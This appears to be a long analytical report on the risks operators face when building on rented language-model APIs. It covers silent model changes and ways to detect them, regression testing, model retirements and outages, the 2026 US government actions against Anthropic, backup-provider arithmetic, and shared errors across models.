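The Scorecard measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company with a low score may change its models less often than one with a high score. Meta's result partly reflects an API that was open only to some customers during the study. A co-author audited the evidence behind the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The separate counts are more useful than the totals, which add together points for things as different as a changelog feed and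 a long notice period.

### Watching for changes with one token

Outsiders can also look for changes themselves, although the terms of six of the nine developers may restrict benchmarking. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a very cheap method called log-probability tracking. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few, usually between 5 and 20. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log-probabilities. They do this repeatedly, then compare an earlier batch of replies with a later one:

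S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the replies, aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the earlier batch, and bᵢ is its average in the later one. If three tokens average −0.9, −1.6 and −2.3 in the earlier batch and −1.1, −1.5 and −2.6 in the later one, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. To check whether 0.2 is larger than chance would produce, the researchers shuffle the replies at random, as in model equality testing.

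One letter is enough because fine-tuning or quantization usually changes all the weights, which slightly shifts the model's response to almost any prompt. The method was tested on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. Given one altered and one unaltered copy, it would pick out the altered one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test with 100 algebra questions and 67% for model equality testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint (one model at one provider), compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for model equality testing.

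The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

These changes are suspected, because no provider confirmed them. Two of the four providers the team contacted did not reply. The other two, Lambda and Nebius, would not discuss details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The count probably leaves out many small changes, since the team ignored any shift with S below 1.0, five times the value in the example. It also includes two changes that appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint.

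Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, returned log-probabilities. To detect changes in the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two tokens. With the temperature at zero, both tokens appear when the prompt is repeated. A tiny change to the model usually makes one of them disappear. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint. According to Together AI's changelog, one of the eight changed because the company had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

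Like model equality testing, both methods detect a difference without showing whether the answers got worse, so an alarm is a reason for the insurer to test the model on its own claims. Both methods can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an hourly check will encounter the fault about once every five days, and one odd reply will barely change the average.

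### Why an unchanged average can hide damage

The insurer might run 1,000 labelled claims through the old and new versions and get these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 840 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Each version is right on 900 of the 1,000 claims, so accuracy stays at 90%. But the new version gets 60 claims wrong that the old one got right, and gets another 60 right that the old one got wrong, so 12% of the outcomes changed. Researchers call each of the 60 new errors a negative flip. If these errors are mostly wrongful payments, or mostly Portuguese dental bills, the insurer has a serious problem that the accuracy figure does not show.

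Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of this kind of change, the drift rate:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request from the operator's normal work, gₜ(x) is the current version's outcome for it, and gₜ₊₁(x) is the next version's outcome. For the insurer, the outcome is one of the four queues. In the example, D is 0.12, provided that both versions sent each of the 40 claims they both got wrong to the same wrong queue. With 1,000 claims, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

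A high drift rate is not necessarily bad, since an update that only fixed errors would also raise it. Some drift is random, so the insurer should run the old version twice on the same claims and measure how often the outcomes differ. If they differ on 3% of claims, a drift rate of 3% between versions is no evidence that the update had an effect. The measure also misses changes within an outcome. If the new version approves the same claim but writes the customer a misleading explanation, the claim still goes to the "pay" queue and D doesn't change.

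### Regression tests and release gates

A regression test reruns old cases after a change to check that what worked before still works. A release gate blocks a new version until it passes such tests. Chishti and colleagues recommend writing down the required behaviour first, then testing each kind of risk separately so that a gain in one area cannot hide a loss in another. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time, and have no security violations.

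Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable across the models, but tasks that required an exact data format often broke. One function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but ordinary randomness could explain a single failure. They chose their pass marks by intuition and warn that strict ones can cause many false alarms.

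The insurer can build most of its gate by reusing the 3,000 labelled claims from its acceptance test. It keeps its software on the current snapshot while it runs the claims through both that snapshot and the new one. The new snapshot must meet the original limit for each kind of error, including the 0.5% limit on wrongful payments, and pass the same tests for Portuguese claims and hidden instructions.

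The insurer then looks at the claims whose queue changed, which number 360 if the drift rate is again 12%. Staff have already labelled these claims, so software can separate the improvements from the new errors. If half are new errors, a handler who spends three minutes on each can read all 180 in nine hours. If the new version passes, the insurer starts by sending it a small share of live claims and keeps the old snapshot ready as a fallback.

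The claims also need refreshing, because the old ones will not include a new type of policy or invoice. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one.

A gate can block a change only if the operator can refuse it. If the insurer uses an alias, or the provider alters a filter or a router, the new behaviour reaches customers before any test, and the insurer can only try to detect it quickly. It could run 100 of its claims every night, and the full set whenever the results shift or a log-probability check raises an alarm. It should also record how often handlers overrule the model, since Anthropic found its faults in 2025 through user complaints.

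### The risk of standing still

Freezing a version has its own risks, because many updates are repairs. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an update that reduced the unwanted mixing of Chinese and English that users had reported. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images, under the same model name, and told customers they did not need to do anything. An insurer that sends photographs of invoices to the model would probably want that fix. Anthropic's 2025 repairs also reached customers under the existing model names. If the insurer had been able to freeze the whole service on 31 August, it would have kept all three faults.

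Security is a stronger reason to update. Attackers keep looking for weaknesses after a model's release, and a jailbreak that works on a frozen snapshot will continue to work unless the provider blocks it with a filter. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention new jailbreaks as one reason providers modify their models. None of these studies measures how much riskier an old snapshot becomes over time, so it is hard to say how long an operator can safely wait.

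This argument justifies frequent updates, but it gives providers little reason to make them silently. A provider may have to hide the details of a new safety filter from attackers, but it can still publish the date of the change. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to prompts, filters, routing and computing budgets within a fixed time, and repeat the full safety evaluation only when a model's capabilities or refusals shift substantially. They expect providers to resist because of the cost and the loss of flexibility.

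The insurer can reduce both risks by staying on a snapshot and testing each successor soon after its release. For an urgent security fix, it could first run the tests for wrongful payments and hidden instructions, switch if the new version passes, and finish the other tests afterwards. It will have to switch at some point because providers eventually retire their snapshots.

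## How an operator loses access to a model

A tested snapshot is available only as long as its provider keeps running it. Operators lose access mainly through retirement, outages and government orders. Providers give notice before they retire a model, but the retirement is permanent. Outages happen without warning and usually end within hours. A government order can take effect immediately and last for weeks or permanently.

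### Retirement and notice periods

When a provider shuts down a model, every request to it fails. The end of support for ordinary software is milder, because customers can usually keep running their old copy. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, lists what three large providers promise:

| Provider | Standard models | Preview models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice, or three for specialised variants | As little as two weeks |
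| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | No separate period listed |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, with the exact date fixed later | At least two weeks |

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but that does not keep the service running for customers.

Kim cites trackers that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. At that rate, the hypothetical insurer would have to replace its rented model once or twice a year. Sixty days' notice is enough time to run its labelled claims through a successor, but the notice may go unread because providers often email the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has left. Some developers in Kim's study learned of a retirement only when their software started returning errors.

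### Most applications moved after the shutdown

Kim searched GitHub for code changes made between 2024 and September 2026 that mentioned moving away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model or service. Kim found 22,555 changes and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down, so Kim could compare the date of each change with the shutdown date.

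Two graduate researchers then read a sample of 300 changes and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. The others included updates to lists of available models. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so Kim's correction for them raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to 82%.

Kim overstates the problem by describing these applications as already failing by then. Among the real migrations after shutdown in the sample, 40% repaired a broken product, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and only cleaned up their code later. Since 82% of migrations came after shutdown, the sample suggests that about a third of all migrations were repairs. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers from each provider.

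Only 27% of the late changes came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. In 14 of the 180 real migrations, the failure had also been silent, because the software replaced the error message with output that looked normal. One dog-breed identification application returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the insurer's software put a claim in the pay queue whenever the model failed to respond, retiring the model would cause a series of wrongful payments.

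### Whether longer notice helps

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 13% |

The Assistants API, a set of functions for building chatbots, was the only product with a firm year's notice, and its customers did far better than the rest. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%.

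A year's notice probably helps a good deal, but that estimate of how much is uncertain because it rests on one product. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, while replacing a model often means changing a name, and a bigger job may encourage people to plan ahead. The two GPT-4 previews had almost the same notice but very different results. All the notices shorter than four months in the table were Anthropic's, so the effect of short notice is hard to separate from other differences between the providers' customers. Across 13 retirements, the link between notice and lateness fell just short of statistical significance.

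Popular projects were late as often as obscure ones, and experience did not make projects late less often. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes were late both the first time and afterwards, although the typical delay fell from 45 days to 22.

### The size of the repair

| Type of application | Changes studied | Median files changed | Median lines added |
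|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 |

In 94% of cases the developers had to edit the source code, because they had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. In 26% of cases the name appeared in three or more files. Fine-tuned applications needed the largest repairs because the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model.

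The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 changes. Among the changes that the two readers confirmed, agents, retrieval systems and fine-tuned applications all needed a few hundred lines, while prompt-only applications needed seven. The gap between prompt-only applications and the others is therefore more reliable than the ranking among the others.

The number of lines changed leaves out most of the work that an operator like the insurer must do to replace a model. A six-line change can install a model that misreads Portuguese invoices, so someone has to test the new model. Only 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, although 11% of the changes added at least one line of testing. A new model may also reject settings that the old one accepted, such as a particular temperature, so changing the model name does not always restore the service.

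Few developers left the provider that had retired their model. In 8% of the 2,236 changes that named a replacement, developers moved to a different provider, and in another 16% they added a second provider. In most of the rest, they switched to the successor that the provider recommended. A provider that shortens its notice period therefore seems to lose few customers.

Kim's search covers only public code changes whose descriptions name the old model. It misses projects that switched without mentioning it and projects that never switched. GitHub also limits search results, so the data for the busiest months is incomplete. A company that pays staff to watch for retirements may do better than these projects. It can also add an automated check, as Kim suggests, that compares every model name in its code with the providers' retirement lists and blocks new software releases as a shutdown date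 approaches.

### Counting outages

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted disruptions in the United States from January 2025 to 16 April 2026 using Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results. A disruption day was one on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

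Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, probably in part because its use grew. It received almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period, so later days could pass the threshold just because more people were using it. ChatGPT's median was much higher, so only a much larger problem would count. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had four of the five largest in the data, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000 reports.

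The reports behind Ookla's figures come mostly from people using apps and websites, while an operator's software uses the API, which can keep working when the app fails. The figures are good evidence that outages are common enough to plan for, but an operator can't use them to calculate what percentage of the time its own service will be down. It can estimate that by logging its own failed requests.

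Some outages start in the cloud services that a model provider relies on. Ookla's data include a fault in an Amazon database service on 20 October 2025 and another on 29 October in the part of Microsoft's Azure that directs web traffic. Either fault could affect several AI services at once, because many of them run on the same few clouds.

### The overlapping failures of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all had problems within a few hours. Errors began on several Claude models at about 13:23 UTC and on Grok at 13:30, affecting both services' APIs and apps, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI reported errors in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, shortly before 15:00. Anthropic found the cause of its errors within about 15 minutes but did not finish installing the repair until 16:06, according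 to its status page, as cited in Cornelißen (2026), *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* ("Three hours without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok").

An operator that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have had trouble with both almost from the start. If its backup had been OpenAI, it could have switched during the first hour and a half. After that, the backup's availability would have depended on whether the errors in ChatGPT and Codex also affected OpenAI's API.

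Nobody has established a common cause for the failures. Anthropic called its own an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier. Some press reports blamed Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, or Microsoft's Azure, but neither company's status page showed a major incident when reporters checked. Users also complained about Gemini, although Google acknowledged no fault. The timing could have been a coincidence, or the services could share a component that no public status page covers.

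### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. The department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the episode as part of a licensing system in practice. If that is right, operators should expect more forced withdrawals.

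The withdrawal lasted 19 days. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year would have received about 10,400 in that time, and Fable 5 could not have sorted any of them. The model was withdrawn on the day of the order, so customers had no notice period to test a replacement. Operators on older Claude models presumably kept their service. Keeping an older, already approved model available is therefore a simple precaution against an order aimed at the newest models, but it would not help against an order aimed at the developer as a whole.

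### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon targeted the whole company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

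Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but told the company that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

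The government's first justification depended on Anthropic having backdoor access to models it had already delivered. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic could not see how the department used its special version of Claude and had no technical way to enforce the two bans. The government's remaining argument was that a company so hostile to it in public could not be trusted to protect the integrity of its models.

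An ordinary API customer is more exposed than the Pentagon was, because its provider can refuse its requests at any moment.

### Seven months to remove one supplier

On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September. More than a week after that date, officials still planned to move classified work off Claude by October, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

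The removal took about seven months, a month longer than planned. The South Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* ("Pentagon and Anthropic in conflict: Claude expelled") (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One was Maven, which the data company Palantir runs and the military uses to analyse intelligence. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar was in a good position to know, but he also had a commercial reason to say so.

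Contractors also had to work out what the order covered. The February announcement barred them from all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later described a much narrower restriction to the court. They said that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and that the designation did not even stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for military systems. A contractor that acted on the February announcement may have removed Claude from products that were never affected.

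### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had no good basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She pointed out that shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

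On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

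Both rulings stood after the September decision because each concerned a separate designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, given its record in three earlier cases.

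The courts disagree about the law, but the dispute began with a condition of use that the customer had once accepted. Commercial customers also accept such conditions, usually without negotiating them. An operator should read the conditions before building on a model and check whether its future plans might violate them.

### The arithmetic of a backup

The usual protection against losing a provider is to have a second one. Suppose each of two providers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the share of time when both are down is:

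0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01%

There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the operator would be without a model for about 53 minutes.

The result changes a great deal if some failures have a common cause, such as a cloud platform that both providers rent. Let p be the share of time each provider is down, and s the share of that downtime with a common cause. Both are then down for roughly:

sp + ((1 − s)p)²

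The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that two separate faults overlap. If s is 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 0.11%. That is more than nine hours of downtime a year, over ten times as much as if the failures were independent.

| Arrangement | Time without any model, per year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 88 hours |
| Two providers, independent failures | 53 minutes |
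| Two providers, a tenth of downtime shared | 9.5 hours |
| Three providers, the same tenth shared by all | 8.8 hours |
| Two providers, a twentieth of downtime shared | 5.2 hours |

When providers share a common cause of failure, adding a third that also shares it saves only about 40 minutes, whereas choosing a second that shares less with the first saves over four hours. The operator can ask each provider which cloud and network companies it depends on, though the answers may be incomplete. When one service fails, its customers might also rush to another and overload it. The events of 3 September don't help to estimate s, because nobody knows whether they had a common cause.

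The table also assumes that the backup always takes over. If it fails to do so one time in ten, perhaps because an access key has expired, the operator loses access for nearly eight more hours a year. Testing the switch to the backup every month therefore prevents about as much downtime as removing the common cause.

### Do most developers have a live backup?

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that most application developers keep "hot backups" with other providers, meaning backups that can take over at once. They give this as a reason why a failure at one provider would not stop every application that depends on it. The claim matters to their argument because they also report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. They cite no evidence that most developers keep such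 backups.

In Kim's data, however, only 3% of the migrations were in code that already sent its requests through a layer that could switch between models, or 7% of those that the human readers confirmed. An application needs something like this to have a live backup. The true share could be higher, because the automatic search missed more than half of these layers. But even counting every message that mentioned a switching layer, a gateway or a fallback gives only 20%.

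Large companies with private code may be better prepared than the public projects on GitHub, and Trout and colleagues may have had those companies in mind. But the only measurements so far suggest live backups are uncommon. An operator that buys AI software should ask the supplier to show the backup taking over.

### Which remedy covers which loss

| Remedy | Retirement | Outage | Order or dispute |
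|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Yes, if its model is tested and not retiring too | Yes, except for common causes | Yes, unless the order covers both |
| Routing layer | Makes the switch easier, but only if there is a tested replacement | Switches automatically, but can fail itself | Only with an unaffected provider behind it |
| Stored open weights | Yes | Yes, if the machines are ready | Usually, though an order could forbid their use |
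| Manual fallback | Only for as long as staff can cope | Yes | Yes, for small volumes |

To protect itself against all three causes, the insurer needs a backup model from a different developer. Renting the same Claude model from two cloud platforms would help if one platform failed, but Anthropic's retirement schedule can apply on both, and an order to withdraw the model would probably remove it from both. For a European operator, a backup from a developer outside the United States would also reduce its exposure to US government decisions.

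A routing layer is software that sits between the application and the providers and sends each request to whichever provider is available. It keeps the model's name in one place, which should make a retirement easier to handle. Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller, but the figures don't clearly support this. The median repair added 20 lines in applications with a layer and eight in those without, though applications with a layer may simply be larger. Applications with a layer were also late about as often as those without, at 70% compared with 72%. A layer makes it easier to switch models, but somebody still has to notice the retirement and test the new model. If all requests go through one layer, it also becomes a single point of failure, and they all stop if it fails.

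Storing open weights gives an operator the most independence. No provider can withdraw weights stored on the operator's own disk, and a model running on the operator's own machines keeps working during a cloud outage. Cornelißen recommends this kind of fallback and argues that it does not need to be the strongest model, since a much smaller one can handle most everyday work. Besides the weights, the operator needs suitable chips, the right version of the software, the chat template and somebody who has run the model recently. Keeping chips idle for a large model is expensive. Renting them only when they are needed is cheaper, but they may be unavailable in a widespread outage.

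Insurance is currently a poor substitute. Trout and colleagues report that insurers cap payouts and exclude losses from events such as large outages at AI providers.

### Prompts and tests tuned to one model

The main burden of a backup model is usually keeping it as good as the first. Operators adjust their prompts over months until one model does what they want, and another model may respond quite differently to the same prompts. Kim cites research in which moving prompts between models without reworking them substantially reduced accuracy. An operator with two models therefore needs two sets of prompts and has to make every change to its rules in both.

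The insurer pays for labelling its 3,000 claims only once, because they can be used to test any model. But each model, and every new version of it, has to pass the acceptance test separately, including the tests with hidden instructions. If both models change twice a year and handlers spend nine hours reading the new errors each time, as in the earlier example, they spend 36 hours a year on this instead of 18. That is manageable for the insurer. For an agent with hundreds of prompts and tools, or a fine-tuned model that needs retraining, a second version may take nearly as much work as the first.

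The backup needs to do only part of the main model's work. While it is in use, the insurer could switch off automatic payments and have a member of staff confirm each queue the backup suggests. A weaker model is acceptable under those conditions, and it needs less testing. The backup would still not protect the insurer from mistakes that both models make.

The amount of protection worth buying depends on how long the work can wait. The insurer's claims can wait overnight, so nine hours a year without a model would delay around 200 claims by less than a day. A live backup would be hard to justify for that alone. A hospital or an emergency call centre could not wait, so it would need one.

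A long loss of access, like the one in June, is a greater risk to the insurer. Sorting about 550 claims a day by hand, at three minutes each, would take 27.5 hours of work a day, or roughly four people. The insurer could find them for 19 days if enough handlers still knew how to sort claims without the model. If staff sorted a small share of claims by hand every week, they would keep that skill and produce newly labelled claims for the next acceptance test.

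## How one model's flaws become everyone's flaws

A second model protects an operator from mistakes only if it gets different cases wrong. The same applies to people who depend on several operators. Suppose 100,000 people apply to three lenders, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of applicants. If the lenders use separate models with independent errors, the share of people whom all three wrongly reject is:

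0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 = 0.0125%

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of the same 100,000 applicants. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly reject about 12 or 13 of the same people. If they share one model and one cut-off, all three wrongly reject the same 5,000. Each lender's error rate is 5% in both cases, so none of them could see the difference in its own figures.

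Errors can overlap even when the lenders share nothing, because some applicants are harder to judge. Suppose 10% of applicants have unusual records, and each lender wrongly rejects 32% of them and 2% of everyone else. Each lender's error rate is still 5%, but all three now wrongly reject the same 328 or so applicants out of 100,000, 26 times as many as if their errors were independent.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lower total quality

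Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that the algorithm will fail for all of them at once when conditions change, like a field of identical crops struck by one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and candidates accept any offer. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own interviewers or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two sets of interviewers make independent errors. Total quality is the combined value of the two people hired.

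In a simplified example, the pool contains one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. A firm's interviewers rank the outstanding candidate last 20% of the time, while the algorithm does so only 10% of the time.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | 48% | 96% |
| One uses the algorithm | 54% with the algorithm, 44% without | 98% |
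| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 90% |

With interviewers, the outstanding candidate goes unhired only if both firms overlook them, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With a shared algorithm, the second firm always repeats the first firm's mistake, so the candidate goes unhired 10% of the time.

Both firms will still buy the algorithm. Switching raises a firm's chance from 48% to 54% if its rival uses interviewers, and from 44% to 45% if its rival has already switched. Both firms therefore end up at 45%, down from the 48% they started with. If the algorithm overlooked the outstanding candidate only 3% of the time, sharing it would beat two sets of interviewers. Sharing does harm here because the algorithm is better than the interviewers, but not by enough to make up for the lost second opinion.

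Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that picks second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions. In another, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates the second firm did better by using the same ranking as its rival.

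The losses in their examples are mostly small. In one example with three candidates, total quality was about 4% lower than with interviewers. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

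This mechanism applies to firms competing for the same people, so it matters little for insurers that sort separate claims. It also explains why a fresh second opinion is useful within one organisation. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that, under their conditions, a committee hiring two people should rank the remaining candidates again after its first choice instead of taking the runner-up.

### Outcome homogenization

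Their result concerns the quality of the firms' choices. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker, and measured it with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

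Independent errors would give an H of 1. For the three lenders, H is 1 with independent models, 26 with the unusual records and 400 with one shared model.

Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of small models on loan and census data. In some groups, all the models used the same training examples, while in others each model used a separate sample from the same source. Sharing examples generally made the models more likely to fail the same people, even though their accuracy hardly changed.

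Sharing a base model had mixed effects on whether models made the same mistakes. Image classifiers built on CLIP, a large public model, made less similar errors than classifiers trained from scratch on one narrow set of photographs. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broader training kept its classifiers from learning that set's quirks. Training only a small final layer on top of a frozen base model led to more shared failures than fine-tuning all the weights.

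Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured the effect in products on sale. They used the recorded answers of commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on 11 datasets, with three competing systems for each. These are the results for six of the datasets, with the independent rate calculated from the three systems' error rates:

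| Task (dataset) | Best system wrong | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Sentiment of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Sentiment of reviews (SHOP) | 7.8% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

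H, the ratio of observed shared failures to those expected by chance, ranges from 3 for IMDB to about 260 for FLUENT. The highest values can mislead because accurate systems would almost never fail together by chance, so even a few shared errors produce a huge ratio. The rate of shared failure is more useful. When the best system failed, both of its competitors typically failed too in about half of the cases, so a customer who switched after a failure would often have gained nothing.

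Updates did little to reduce the failures shared by all three systems. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points. Its system stopped misclassifying 78 reviews that all three had got wrong, but it made new errors on 78 others that both competitors also got wrong. Across all the updates in the study, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

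People also make the same mistakes as each other. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, the errors of two dermatologists overlapped more than those of two AI models. But the models' overlap depended on skin colour. For the darkest skin, both models failed on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. For the lightest skin, this happened 1.5 points less often than if they were independent. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin colour.

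### Shared errors across companies

The systems in that study were specialised products from 2020 to 2022. For language models, the main evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which analysed over 350 models. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

When 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a harder set, given to 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

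After allowing for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the set where the researchers could check it. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An operator that picks the two best models on the market may therefore choose two that make the same mistakes. The newest models in the study date from late 2024, so it is unclear how far this pattern has continued.

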